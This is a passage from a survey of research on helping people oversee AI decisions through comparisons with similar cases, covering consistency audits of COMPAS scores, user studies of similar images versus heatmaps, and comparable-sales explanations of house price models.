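| Reoffending, with only age and previous offences | 1,342 | 4.2% |
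| Age and previous offences, with outcomes set by a rule | 907 | 100% |
| Dutch tort law | 1,024 | 98.6% |
| Welfare benefit | 99,988 | 48.5% or 71.1% |
| Welfare benefit, without sex, type of patient and distance | 96,348 | 100% |

The welfare outcomes contain no errors, yet up to half of the cases are inconsistent. The cause is the distance to the hospital, which has no fixed direction because it must be short if the spouse is an in-patient and long if the spouse is an out-patient. Over the whole dataset, distance therefore favours neither outcome. The two statistical methods that the researchers used to infer directions disagreed about distance, more or less by chance, so the table gives two figures. Every conflict disappeared when the researchers removed distance and the two features that matter only in combination with others, and adjusted the rule to match.

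So a low percentage can indicate a problem with the decisions only if they are supposed to follow precedent and each feature always pushes the decision in the same direction. Risk scores seem to meet both conditions.

### Why a regression formula should score 100%

COMPAS's developers have repeatedly said that its risk scores come from regression models. *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), which Northpointe published for the program's users, describes the scales for general and violent reoffending as linear equations. Van Woerkom proves that such a program cannot contradict itself. The theorem covers all generalized linear models, a family that includes linear and logistic regression. To make a prediction, these models multiply each feature $x_i$ by a fixed weight $\beta_i$, add up the results and apply a function $m$ to the total:

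$$\hat{y} = m\Bigl(\beta_0 + \sum_{i} \beta_i x_i\Bigr)$$

The function $m$ can be nonlinear, but it never switches between increasing and decreasing. In logistic regression, for example, it converts the total into a number between 0 and 1, and a higher total always gives a higher number.

One of van Woerkom's examples illustrates the proof. A small logistic regression fitted to the Broward County data adds 0.11 to the total for each previous offence and subtracts 0.03 for each year of age. If one unmarried man is 21 with three offences and another is 18 with ten, the 18-year-old's total is higher by 0.09 because of his age and by 0.77 because of his offences. No feature lowers his total relative to the other man's, so his score must also be higher (0.73 against 0.54). The same reasoning applies whenever one person is at least as risky as another on every feature. Each term in the sum is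 at least as large, so the total and the score are too. No two cases can conflict, so the consistency percentage is always 100.

To use the theorem, an overseer needs to know whether each weight is positive or negative, but not how large it is. The overseer can therefore check a company's claim about a secret formula without seeing the formula. A system that passes may not be a regression, however, because any formula in which each feature always raises or always lowers the score would also pass.

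In the 2024 audit, the raw COMPAS scores had 0% consistency for general reoffending, violent reoffending and failure to appear. The audit compared 11,671 assessments on age, age at first arrest, sex, previous offences and whether the person had a partner. Van Woerkom's thesis used fuller data, with nine of the inputs to the general score and 13 of the inputs to the violent score, and consistency was still 0%.

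### The inputs that the public data lack

One explanation is that the researchers had the directions wrong. Van Woerkom considers this unlikely, since most inputs describe a person's criminal history, and a more extensive history should clearly mean more risk. Van Woerkom and colleagues also let two statistical methods choose the directions, and the raw scores still never rose above 1%.

Another possibility is that COMPAS treats age in a more complicated way than its maker, Equivant, suggests. Cynthia Rudin and her colleagues had concluded from the same data that the scores depend on age nonlinearly. Equivant disputed this and repeated that it used logistic regression. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) replied in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* that the program might transform age before putting it into the regression. But nonlinearity alone would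 not produce conflicts, because the proof holds as long as each extra year lowers the score by some amount. Age could explain the result only if getting older sometimes raised the score.

Van Woerkom thinks the most likely cause of these conflicts is that the public data lack some of the inputs COMPAS uses. ProPublica received the scores but not the questionnaire answers behind them, and compiled people's criminal histories itself by matching names and dates of birth. Suppose Defendant 3 in the example above received a 4, which conflicts with Defendant 1's 5. Now suppose COMPAS also rates drug problems from 1 to 10, and Defendant 1 has an 8 on that scale and Defendant 3 a 4. Defendant 3 is no longer at least as risky as Defendant 1 on every input, so the rule doesn't apply and the conflict disappears. The developers say the general score does take drug problems into account, but the public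 data contain no such rating.

This explanation is plausible, but it can't be tested without the missing answers. Even with those answers, a rise in consistency would be weak evidence. Adding an input can remove conflicts but never create them, because two people must then be comparable on one more feature. A column of random numbers would have raised the percentage too. To show that drug problems explain a conflict, one would need to establish that COMPAS used them in those two cases.

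The figure of 0% also sounds worse than it is, because it means only that every defendant has at least one conflicting peer among thousands. A few unusual records could be enough to produce that result. Rudin and colleagues had found many people in the data with long criminal records and low scores. Van Woerkom suspects that these records cause much of the inconsistency, but did not check.

### The supervision levels

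COMPAS also recommends a supervision level from 1 to 4, based mainly on its own risk scores. Those scores are in the public data, so missing inputs are much less of a concern. Van Woerkom tested about 12,000 recommendations against the three risk scores and found that 81% were consistent, compared with 84% in the earlier 2024 audit.

The program reports each risk score in two forms. The raw score is a number such as 0.14, with no obvious meaning. The decile score, from 1 to 10, shows where the raw score ranks within a norm group, a sample of offenders used for comparison. A decile of 7 means the raw score is above the lowest 60% of the group and below the highest 30%. When van Woerkom replaced the raw scores with deciles, the recommendations became 100% consistent.

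That should be impossible, because van Woerkom proves that binning the inputs (replacing exact values with ranges) can never raise consistency. If one person's raw score is at least as high as another's, their decile must be too. Binning therefore keeps every existing comparison and conflict, and it can create new conflicts because people with slightly different raw scores may now be tied. When van Woerkom and colleagues replaced the deciles with the labels "low", "medium" and "high", consistency fell from 100% to 72%.

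Two defendants in the data show what went wrong. Deciles are in brackets.

| | Defendant A | Defendant B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to appear | 21 (3) | 19 (3) |
| General reoffending | 0.14 (7) | 0.11 (8) |
| Violent reoffending | −0.95 (9) | −1.21 (8) |
| Recommended supervision level | 3 | 4 |

Defendant A has a higher raw score than Defendant B on all three risks but a lower supervision level, so the two cases conflict. In deciles, Defendant B has the higher score for general reoffending. The conflict then disappears because neither defendant is at least as risky as the other on every input. But no single conversion table could place Defendant B's raw score of 0.11 in a higher decile than Defendant A's 0.14.

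In 2024 van Woerkom and colleagues called this an error in ProPublica's dataset. They mentioned that COMPAS might have used different norm groups, for instance for men and women, but thought this unlikely because both defendants were men and fairly close in age (23 and 31). The thesis concludes that different norm groups were the cause after all.

To identify possible norm groups, van Woerkom drew a network in which each point was an assessment and a line joined any two assessments whose conversions from raw score to decile could not have come from the same table. An algorithm then coloured the points so that no line joined two of the same colour, with each colour representing a possible norm group. The scores for general reoffending and failure to appear each needed three colours, and those for violent reoffending needed one. For general reoffending, the range of raw scores above 0.01 and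 up to 0.19 is decile 7 in one reconstructed group and decile 8 in another. Both groups are more than 99.5% male, although the algorithm had no information about sex.

*Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* supports this explanation. It lists eight norm groups, four for each sex: prison and parole, jail, probation, and a composite. COMPAS can therefore use different tables to convert two men's scores to deciles. The guide also warns that deciles are "always linked to the norm group", so a low decile for violence may not mean low risk if the group consists of very violent offenders. Many studies of the Broward County data, including ProPublica's, nevertheless compared deciles as if they were on one scale. The reconstruction is approximate because the groups' ranges overlap and some people would fit in more than one.

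The 100% figure doesn't show whether the recommendations are fair. A New York manual explains how COMPAS calculates supervision levels there, and its description matches the Broward County results. The program probably worked from the deciles and applied its rule every time. But the rule gave Defendant A less supervision than someone with lower raw scores on all three risks. A check that used only deciles would have missed this difference, and an overseer would have to decide whether a difference in norm group justifies it.

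### What to do with a conflict

A conflict between two cases may mean that a system is arbitrary, that it used information the overseer cannot see, or that one of the records is wrong. The comparison alone does not show which. One researcher suspected faulty data behind two defendants' conflicting scores in 2024, then different norm groups in 2025. The scores had not changed, but reconstructing the conversion tables had provided new evidence.

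An agency that uses COMPAS can find the cause of a conflict more easily than outside researchers can. It can look up the questionnaire answers and check a record for mistakes, and according to the guide it also selects the norm group. If it repeated the test with all of the inputs and one conversion table, missing information could not explain any remaining conflicts. The individual pairs would be more useful to the agency than the percentage, because it could open the two files in each pair and compare their inputs.

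## Similar images versus heatmaps in image classification

The most direct studies of whether comparisons help people make better decisions use photographs. The tests of precedent methods and COMPAS scores did not measure this. In the photo studies, an AI names what a photo shows, and the overseer judges whether the name is right, using either similar photos or a heatmap. A heatmap is a feature attribution that colours the parts of the photo that contributed most to the output.

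### How a network produces heatmaps and neighbours

An image classifier passes a photo through many layers of calculation. The later layers produce hundreds of small grids of numbers, each showing where in the photo a certain visual pattern appears and how strongly. Both similar-image explanations and heatmaps can start from these grids.

GradCAM, a common heatmap method, calculates how much the score for the predicted label would rise if the numbers in each grid rose slightly. It averages these effects to give each grid a weight, adds up the weighted grids and stretches the result over the photo:

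$$\text{heatmap} = \max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Bigr), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

Here $A^k$ is the $k$-th grid, $Z$ is the number of cells in it, and $y$ is the score for the label. The heatmap may highlight a dog's face, but it cannot show what about the face mattered.

The same grids can supply the distances for nearest-neighbour search. The program treats all the numbers in them as one long list, $f(x)$, and the distance between the subject photo $x$ and a training photo $x'$ is

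$$d(x, x') = \lVert f(x) - f(x') \rVert_2$$

### An experiment with 320 people

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores*, recruited 320 people online. Each participant saw 30 test photos with the AI's label and its confidence, and answered yes or no to whether the label was right. About half of them judged photos from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories of animals and everyday objects. The others judged photos of dogs from 120 breeds. Each participant worked with one of five displays:

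- the label and confidence score only
- a GradCAM heatmap
- a heatmap from extremal perturbation, a method that searches for the small set of pixels that gives the label the highest score
- a heatmap from a separate program that highlights the most noticeable object and ignores the classifier
- the three nearest neighbours among training photos with the predicted label

The researchers also calculated how well the AI would do alone if it accepted its own label whenever its confidence passed a threshold.

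The AI had labelled a third of the photos correctly and a third wrongly. The rest were adversarial, meaning the researchers had altered the pixels almost imperceptibly to make the AI mislabel them. Before each question, all participants saw a short definition of the label and three random photos of it. The experiment therefore tested whether similar examples are more useful than random ones, which is a harder test than comparing similar examples with none.

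| Display | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| GradCAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Noticeable object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people shown neighbours did significantly better than those shown GradCAM or the noticeable-object heatmap. On dogs, people shown neighbours or extremal perturbation did significantly worse than those shown only the confidence score. The effect of neighbours also differed between ImageNet and dogs when the photos were adversarial. People shown neighbours correctly rejected 75% of the adversarial ImageNet labels, about 4 points more than people shown only the confidence score. For adversarial dogs, the averages imply that people correctly rejected roughly 58% of the labels with neighbours and 68% with confidence only.

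The researchers repeated the ImageNet test with 11 machine learning experts. The six who saw neighbours averaged 77%, and the five who saw GradCAM averaged 68%, but these groups are too small to support strong conclusions.

The AI was wrong two-thirds of the time in this experiment, far more often than in normal use, so Nguyen and colleagues also estimated accuracy on unaltered photos mixed in their natural proportions. On ImageNet, the AI alone reached 81%, people with confidence scores 85%, and people with either neighbours or the best heatmap about 89%. On dogs, people with neighbours did best at 83%, the AI alone reached 81%, and people with heatmaps did worse than the AI. When most of the AI's labels are right, the advantage of neighbours over heatmaps on ImageNet therefore nearly disappears, while on dogs the ranking reverses in favour of neighbours.

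### Telling right labels from wrong ones

When most labels are wrong, people can raise their accuracy by rejecting more of them. A better measure is the share of correct labels people accept minus the share of wrong labels they accept. The percentages below cover the unaltered photos, half of which the AI had labelled correctly.

| Display | ImageNet: right labels accepted | ImageNet: wrong labels accepted | Gap | Dogs: right labels accepted | Dogs: wrong labels accepted | Gap |
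|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 85.6 | 39.2 | 46.4 | 75.1 | 58.3 | 16.8 |
| GradCAM | 89.1 | 40.6 | 48.5 | 77.8 | 60.5 | 17.3 |
| Extremal perturbation | 86.7 | 39.7 | 47.0 | 79.0 | 67.5 | 11.5 |
| Noticeable object | 83.8 | 39.6 | 44.2 | 71.2 | 53.8 | 17.4 |
| Three neighbours | 89.3 | 36.7 | 52.6 | 79.6 | 67.0 | 12.6 |

On ImageNet, seeing neighbours helped people tell right labels from wrong ones, as they accepted more of the right labels and fewer of the wrong ones. On dogs, people who saw neighbours accepted more of both, with a larger increase for wrong labels. Neighbours did not make people generally more inclined to reject the AI's labels in either test.

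The difference probably arises because all three neighbours came from the predicted class. When the AI mistook a bee eater for a lorikeet, photos of lorikeets exposed the error because lorikeets have a distinct blue and orange pattern that bee eaters lack. When it mistook an Eskimo dog for a malamute, the photos of malamutes looked much like the subject, and people who didn't know the breeds took the resemblance as confirmation. They needed to know whether the dog looked more like a malamute than like an Eskimo dog, but the display included no photos of Eskimo dogs for comparison.

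People accepted the fewest wrong dog labels when they saw the noticeable-object heatmap, although it contained no information about the classifier. Nguyen and colleagues think its poor highlighting made people distrust the AI. An explanation can therefore help people catch errors just by looking bad, but it also leads them to reject more correct labels.

Some of the apparent mistakes people made when shown neighbours were not clearly mistakes. The researchers examined ImageNet photos that the AI had been unsure about and that people shown neighbours had got wrong. About 63% of these photos had debatable official labels. In one case, the nearest neighbour showed practically the same scene as the subject photo but had a different label. An overseer checking data quality would want to see such a pair.

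### One neighbour from each likely class

*PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used photos of 200 bird species, many of which are hard to tell apart. Instead of five photos of the predicted species, it showed people one photo from each of the five species that the classifier ranked most likely, adding the alternatives that the older display lacked. The study tested the new display on 27 people and the older one on 33, with equal numbers of right and wrong labels.

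| | Predicted species only | Five likeliest species |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted | 91.0% | 79.8% |
| Wrong labels accepted | 77.7% | 50.7% |
| Gap | 13.3 points | 29.1 points |
| Overall accuracy | 54.6% | 64.6% |

People who saw several species rejected more of both the correct and the incorrect labels, but the gap between the two rejection rates more than doubled, so they had also become better at telling correct labels from incorrect ones.

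Whether the new display would help in practice depends on how often the AI errs. Over the whole test set, the AI was right on 88.6% of photos. If people behaved the same way at that accuracy, then in every 100 photos the extra species would help them catch about 3 more errors but make them reject about 10 more correct labels. That trade is worthwhile only if accepting an error is more than about three times as harmful as rejecting a correct label, which might be true in medicine but is unlikely in sorting bird photos.

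### Choosing a measure of similarity

The same team also used neighbours to correct the classifier automatically. They trained a second network on pairs of lookalike birds, then had it compare each subject photo with one neighbour from each of the ten most likely species. Choosing the species by this network's scores alone gave 87.7% accuracy, compared with only 60.2% using the classifier's own internal distances. Those distances are a common way to choose neighbours for users, but they are poor at separating lookalikes, which are the cases where an overseer most needs help.

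Internal distances can also differ from what people perceive as similar. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, trained a network to classify images and to match human judgments of similarity at the same time. They showed people a reference image $x^r$ and two others, and recorded which one they considered closer ($x^+$) and which farther ($x^-$). Training minimised

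$$\lambda\Bigl[-\sum \log p(y \mid x)\Bigr] + (1-\lambda)\Bigl[\sum \max\bigl(d(x^r,x^+) - d(x^r,x^-) + 1,\ 0\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The left-hand bracket penalises the network for giving the correct label $y$ a low probability. The right-hand bracket penalises it unless the image that people judged closer is also closer in the network by at least 1. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the two brackets have equal weight.

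The researchers then showed people the nearest neighbour from each class, without the AI's label, and asked them to classify the image. Laypeople looking for pneumonia in chest X-rays reached 79.1% accuracy, 15.3% higher than with neighbours from an ordinary classifier. The new neighbours raised accuracy at telling butterflies from moths by 34.8% compared with the ordinary classifier's, but by only 17.8% compared with random examples. People would therefore have done better with random examples than with the photos the ordinary classifier treated as most similar.

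Liu and colleagues warn that examples chosen to match human perception can persuade people without justifying the prediction if one model makes the prediction and another, more human-like model picks the examples. They therefore trained a single network for both tasks. They also showed that the choice of examples can strongly steer a decision, using a simulation with two fictional insect species. A simulated person judged similarity only by tail length and texture, which have nothing to do with the species. It chose correctly 76% of the time when given the nearest example of each species, but agreed with the AI every time when given the nearest example of the AI's choice and the most distant example of the other species. The AI in this simulation was always right, but selecting examples this way would also produce agreement with a wrong label.

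### Retrieved images in skin cancer diagnosis

In medicine, similar images have produced conflicting results. *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020) tested 302 people from 41 countries, more than half of them board-certified dermatologists. The participants sorted photos of pigmented skin lesions into seven diagnostic categories, first unaided and then with one kind of support. Accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% when they saw the AI's probability for each category, but did not improve when they saw similar images with known diagnoses.

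Participants needed an average of 16.5 seconds with the retrieved images and 4.6 seconds with the probabilities, and they enlarged fewer of the images as the test went on. Tschandl, Rinner and Kittler blame the laziness of human minds in *Human and artificial intelligence make a great team*, a later account of the project. But the task was also harder than in the ImageNet experiment, because participants had to work out one of seven diagnoses from the resemblances rather than just accept or reject the AI's label.

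Probabilities give an answer directly, which is dangerous when the answer is wrong. When Tschandl and colleagues altered the probabilities to favour a random wrong diagnosis, a median gain of 9.5 points became a loss of 6.3 points, and even experts did worse than they had without help. They tested faulty support only with probabilities, so it is unclear whether similar images would have protected people from the error.

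*Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation* (Gassner, Barranco Garcia and colleagues, 2023) reports a much better result with similar images. One dermatologist and eight residents at a Zurich hospital each diagnosed 100 lesions. After a day's break, they diagnosed the same lesions again, this time with the six most similar images for each lesion, which had coloured borders showing the diagnosis. Average accuracy rose from 62.2% to 84.9%. They corrected 224 of their earlier mistakes and changed only 20 correct answers to wrong ones.

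This experiment had no control group, and readers saw the same lesions twice, although the researchers rotated them. Counting the borders, without comparing any lesions, could also explain the size of the gain, because choosing the most common diagnosis among the six images would have been right 89.2% of the time. Only two of the nine readers did better than that. Readers who merely count are still relying on the AI, because they follow its search results even though no prediction appears on the screen.

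Heatmaps also proved useful in skin cancer research in a different way, by revealing a general clue that a network used and people tended to miss. Using GradCAM, Tschandl and colleagues found that their network gave unusual weight to the skin around actinic keratoses, lesions caused by sun damage. When they taught medical students to look for sun damage in the background, the students' accuracy on these lesions rose from 32.5% to 47.3%.

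### When a peer adds evidence

Decision theory offers a way to predict when an explanation will help. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, measure an explanation by how much it improves a decision. They start from an ideal reader who knows how all the available information relates to the truth and always chooses the best action. If $V$ is the information, $s$ the true state of affairs and $u(a, s)$ the payoff of action $a$, this reader's expected payoff is

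$$R_V = \mathbb{E}_{v}\Bigl[\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[u(a,s) \mid V = v\bigr]\Bigr]$$

In their medical example, a doctor decides whether to do a biopsy. Finding a disease is worth 1, an unnecessary biopsy is worth 0, and not doing a biopsy is worth 0.5. Let $X$ be everything known about the patient, $\hat{Y}$ the AI's prediction and $Z$ the explanation. Guo and colleagues prove that

$$R_{X \cup \hat{Y} \cup Z} = R_{X \cup \hat{Y}}$$

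A program computed the explanation from the patient's data and the prediction. The reader already had both, so the explanation is no use to an ideal reader and can help only people who fail to extract everything from that information.

The proof applies to neighbours as well as heatmaps because its ideal reader already knows which kinds of image go with which diagnosis. Real overseers don't, so a peer can give them new evidence if they can see how it bears on the subject case. Someone who has never seen a lorikeet can learn what one looks like from a photo with a verified label, whereas a heatmap points them back to the photo they are already looking at. The malamute photos also had labels, but most participants could not see the differences that mattered. If the peer's label is only another output of the same AI, it provides no such evidence about the correct answer, although it can still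 reveal an inconsistency.

Calculations with real chest X-ray data fit this account. On their own, similar examples gave the ideal reader more information about the patient's condition than LIME or SHAP. None of these explanations added much to the decisions the researchers had reconstructed from radiologists' reports, so a peer case that would help a novice may add little for an expert.

Similar examples did not have the same advantage over heatmaps when people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. In a reanalysis of an earlier experiment, Guo and colleagues found that heatmaps over the words raised accuracy by 10 points and similar reviews by 8, a difference well within the margin of error. Highlighting random words raised it by 7 points, so most of the heatmaps' benefit may not have depended on which words they marked. Comparing two reviews also takes more effort than comparing two photos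 of birds. Cases with many numeric features, such as houses, are similarly hard to compare.

### What people do with attributions

Heatmaps may have done little in the image experiments because people could recognise the objects without them. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by using artificial curves that meant nothing to participants. A simulated AI classified each curve by whether a certain stretch contained a peak or a valley, and a heatmap marked that stretch. The 200 participants practised with feedback and then predicted the AI's decisions without feedback.

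With perfectly placed heatmaps, participants were right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy fell to 54% when the heatmap covered only 70% of the correct stretch, and to 52.5% at 55% coverage. Even with perfect heatmaps, some participants stayed near chance. Participants had to work out for themselves what to look for in the marked area, and only 14 of the 51 who saw perfect heatmaps could name the pattern that the AI used.

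Attributions worked better with tables of data. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) showed people five features of a case, such as a wine's acidity and alcohol content, with a bar for how far each feature pushed towards one label or the other. In interviews with 20 students, everyone who saw these bars roughly added them up and chose the label with the larger total. In a test with 335 people, those who saw the bars predicted the AI's output significantly better than those who saw no explanation.

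Adding up the bars works as a strategy because the shares from methods such as SHAP add up to the output. An overseer reviewing a decision usually has the output already, and the bars would add up to it whether the AI was right or wrong.

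## House price estimates explained by comparable sales

To value a house, property appraisers take a similar house that sold recently, called a comparable, and adjust its sale price for each difference between the two. For instance, if a comparable sold for $500,000 and has a smaller garden than the house being valued, an appraiser might add $10,000.

Fannie Mae's *Adjustments to Comparable Sales* (2025), which applies to American lenders that sell mortgages to the company, requires each adjustment to reflect what local buyers pay for the difference. An appraiser may not use a rule of thumb of $20 per square foot if market analysis supports $100. The resulting valuation must also lie within the range of the comparables' adjusted prices.

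*Comparables XAI* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses the same practice to explain AI predictions, but its adjustments come from the model instead of the market. An adjustment therefore shows how much a difference changes the model's prediction, and an overseer who knows the market can judge whether that amount is reasonable.

### Four ways to use a comparable

The simplest version leaves the comparables unadjusted. It averages their prices and counts the more similar houses more heavily:

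$$\bar{y}_s = \frac{\sum_c \rho_c\, y_c}{\sum_c \rho_c}$$

Here $y_c$ is the price of comparable $c$, and $\rho_c$ is its similarity to the subject $s$. If every comparable is larger than the subject, this estimate will probably be too high.

Another version fits a linear regression to the comparables and applies it to the subject:

$$\check{y}_s = \sum_r w^{(r)} x_s^{(r)} + b$$

The subject's value on attribute $r$ is $x_s^{(r)}$, and the weight $w^{(r)}$ is the price of one more unit of that attribute. A model with six attributes has seven numbers to determine, but people in the main experiment saw at most four comparables. Many different sets of weights can fit four houses perfectly, so an individual weight may mean very little.

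Linear adjustment uses LIME to fit a separate straight-line formula to the model's predictions around each comparable, then adjusts that comparable's price with the formula's weights. This is close to what appraisers do, but a straight line can be badly wrong when the two houses are very different. An extra 500 square feet might add far more to the price of a cottage than to that of a mansion.

The fourth version, trace adjustment, moves from the comparable to the subject through a series of hypothetical houses, ideally changing one attribute at a time. Each step $\tau$ has its own straight-line formula, so the whole trace can follow a curve in the model's predictions:

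$$\tilde{y}_\tau(x) = w_\tau^\top x + b_\tau$$

Many routes lead from one house to another. To select one, training minimises a weighted sum of five penalties:

$$L = \lambda_F L_F + \lambda_S L_S + \lambda_D L_D + \lambda_M L_M + \lambda_E L_E$$

- Faithfulness ($L_F$): the trace should match the model's predictions.
- Sparsity ($L_S$): each step should change as little as possible.
- Disjointness ($L_D$): each attribute should change only once along the trace.
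- Monotonicity ($L_M$): attributes and prices should not go up and then down again.
- Evenness ($L_E$): the steps should change the price by similar amounts.

The last four make a trace easier to read, but Zhang and colleagues found that stronger penalties for them also made it less faithful.

### One house and two comparables

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the trace version with this example. Prices are in dollars, and the three houses are the same age and have the same building quality.

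| | Subject | Comparable 1 | Adjustment | Comparable 2 | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathrooms | 1½ | 1½ | 0 | 1 | +3,100 |
| Living area (sq ft) | 910 | 1,180 | −76,800 | 1,400 | −98,700 |
| Condition | 4 | 3 | +2,800 | 4 | 0 |
| Miles to downtown | 2.34 | 2.39 | +44,800 | 2.45 | +47,900 |
| Actual price | Unknown | 600,000 | | 710,000 | |
| Adjusted price | | 570,700 | | 662,300 | |
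| Weight in the average | | 46% | | 54% | |
| AI's prediction | 504,600 | 554,400 | | 630,000 | |

The trace for Comparable 1 starts at its sale price of $600,000. Reducing its size to 910 square feet lowers the price to $523,200, improving its condition raises it to $525,900, and moving it slightly closer to downtown raises it to $570,700. The weighted average of the two comparables' adjusted prices is $620,200.

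The AI predicted $504,600 for the subject, which is lower than both adjusted prices, so an appraiser following Fannie Mae's rule could not have chosen that value based on these comparables. The AI also underestimated both comparables, by 7.6% and 11.3%. An overseer therefore has good reason to suspect that its prediction for the subject is too low.

One of the adjustments also looks suspicious. Moving Comparable 1 closer to downtown by 0.05 miles, or about 80 metres, adds $44,800, but moving Comparable 2 more than twice as far adds only $47,900. The fault may be in the trace instead of the model. The trace does not follow the model exactly, because the adjustments lower the price of Comparable 1 by a total of $29,200, while the AI predicts a price $49,800 lower for the house being valued than for Comparable 1. An overseer could check whether the trace or the model is at fault by running the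 model on the hypothetical houses along the trace.

### The order of the adjustments

Another difficulty with changing one attribute at a time is that the amount assigned to each can depend on the order of the changes. Suppose a model values houses at 100 × area × quality. A peer with an area of 1 and a quality of 2 is worth 200, and a subject with an area of 2 and a quality of 3 is worth 600. The difference to explain is 400.

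| | Area's share | Quality's share |
|---|---|---|
| Change area first (200 → 400 → 600) | 200 | 200 |
| Change quality first (200 → 300 → 600) | 300 | 100 |
| Shapley value (the average of the two) | 250 | 150 |

Both orders, area first or quality first, describe the model correctly. Extra area is worth more in a better house, so area receives a larger share of the price difference when quality changes first.

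The order in which features are added can even determine whether a feature seems to help or hurt. In *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, Gosiewska and Biecek (2019) trained a model on data from Titanic passengers, and it gave a two-year-old boy in second class a 96% chance of survival. Travelling in second class lowered his predicted chance by 7 percentage points if they added class before age, and raised it by 48 points if they added age first. They prove that the Shapley value is the average over all orders, but warn that this average can hide the interaction. Their alternative reports age and class together, as a joint gain of 53.5 points.

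The Shapley value does not depend on an arbitrary choice of order, but in the house example it is 250, and neither step changes the price by that amount. The steps of a trace are easier to check because each one compares two specific houses, and an overseer can run the model on both.

### Attribution with a peer as the baseline

The Shapley calculation for the two houses is already a feature attribution, with the peer as its baseline. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, define this kind of attribution for a subject $x$ and a reference case $r$:

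$$v_{x,r}(S) = f(z(x,r,S)) - f(r)$$

The composite case $z(x,r,S)$ has the subject's values for the features in $S$ and the reference's values for the rest. The Shapley values add up to $f(x) - f(r)$, the difference between the two predictions. Merrick and Taly prove that several common attribution methods are equivalent to computing these Shapley values for many reference cases and averaging them.

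The average can make an important input look unimportant. In one of Merrick and Taly's examples, a model predicted 210 bicycle rentals for a certain hour. The hour of the day received an average share of only 3 rentals because its positive and negative shares cancelled out, but it had the largest share in over 60% of the individual comparisons.

Merrick and Taly therefore recommend choosing reference cases that fit the question. They examined a high-income borrower whom a model had rejected because it predicted a 28% risk of default. When the borrower was compared with all applicants, credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each contributed roughly nothing to that risk. When the borrower was compared only with accepted applicants, they contributed 2, 2 and 3 percentage points, though the number of recently opened accounts was still the main reason, at 11 points.

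In *From Abstract to Actionable*, Xu, Chau and Burden (2025) explain a house's estimated price using a single comparable house as the baseline. All three worked at Zillow, an online property company, one of them as an intern. In their example, the subject house is 430 square feet smaller than the comparable, which lowers its predicted price by $27,000, and has less traffic noise, which raises it by $38,000. The method assigns no dollar amount to features the two houses share. Two ordinary attribution methods valued the subject house's 1,360 square feet at −$97,000 and −$316,000, without giving a specific house size for comparison.

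Comparing a case with a single peer makes the explanation easy to read but may misrepresent the model. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) uses the nearest cases that received a different outcome as its baseline, and measures how well the resulting attributions help someone find changes that would alter the decision. Performance was worse with fewer than 10 of these cases and fell very sharply with only one.

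Choosing a better baseline may not improve decisions either. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested eight kinds of Shapley value, including some with counterfactual baselines, in 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. None of the eight made decisions more accurate than showing no explanation, but explanations consistently made participants more confident. Participants saw the same sort of bar chart whatever the baseline, so the experiment tested the use of peers in the calculation, but not whether examining peer cases helps.

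### How well the adjusted prices fit

Zhang and colleagues first tested their four versions without users, on house sales in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle. Their AI's predictions were off by $107,800 on average. They compared each version's estimate, based on one to eight comparables, with both the true price and the AI's prediction.

Trace adjustment gave the estimates closest to both the AI's predictions and the true prices, followed by linear adjustment. Regression did about as badly as leaving the comparables unadjusted. Trace adjustment is trained to match the AI's predictions, so its closeness to true prices is more informative than its closeness to those predictions. Estimates improved with more comparables and generally got worse when the comparables were less similar. The trends were similar for salaries, energy use, drug sensitivity and crop yields, although using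 less similar cases made little difference to accuracy for drug sensitivity.

The trace also gave the narrowest range of adjusted prices, which could make an estimate look more certain than it is. The same model adjusts every comparable, so if it overvalues a feature that the subject has and the comparables lack, all of the adjusted prices will be too high.

### What people did with the comparables

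In a formative study, Zhang and colleagues asked 25 university students to think aloud while estimating house prices, salaries or energy use. When shown unadjusted comparables, some students considered only the one or two most similar cases. Others looked at the AI's past errors. One raised an estimate above the AI's prediction because the AI had been too low on all the comparables, which is the same reasoning that casts doubt on the $504,600 prediction. This strategy failed when the AI had been too high on some comparables and too low on others.

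Students without a technical background struggled with the regression weights, and some weights made little sense. One student objected to a large weight on education for an employee with 25 years of experience. A student of real estate was familiar with linear adjustments, but another student wondered where the amounts came from. The traces showed this, though several students found them overwhelming. After a few practice cases, one student was convinced by the adjusted prices and felt too lazy to open the detailed table. An overseer who skipped the table would no longer notice a strange adjustment for 80 metres.

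The main experiment had 330 participants, recruited online. Each worked with one of the four versions, on either houses or salaries, and saw between one and four comparables per case. Participants gave a range that they were 90% confident contained the true value, and the midpoint of that range counted as their estimate.

People with trace adjustments made significantly smaller errors than people with any other version, and gave narrower ranges. Linear adjustment did not do better than unadjusted comparables, although the researchers had expected it to. Participants' ratings of helpfulness and ease of use did not differ significantly between versions, so the researchers could not have used them to identify the version that led to the smallest errors.

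People's errors were lower with two or three comparables than with one or four. In the test without users, the calculated estimate had kept improving as comparables were added, so four seems to have been more than people could take in.

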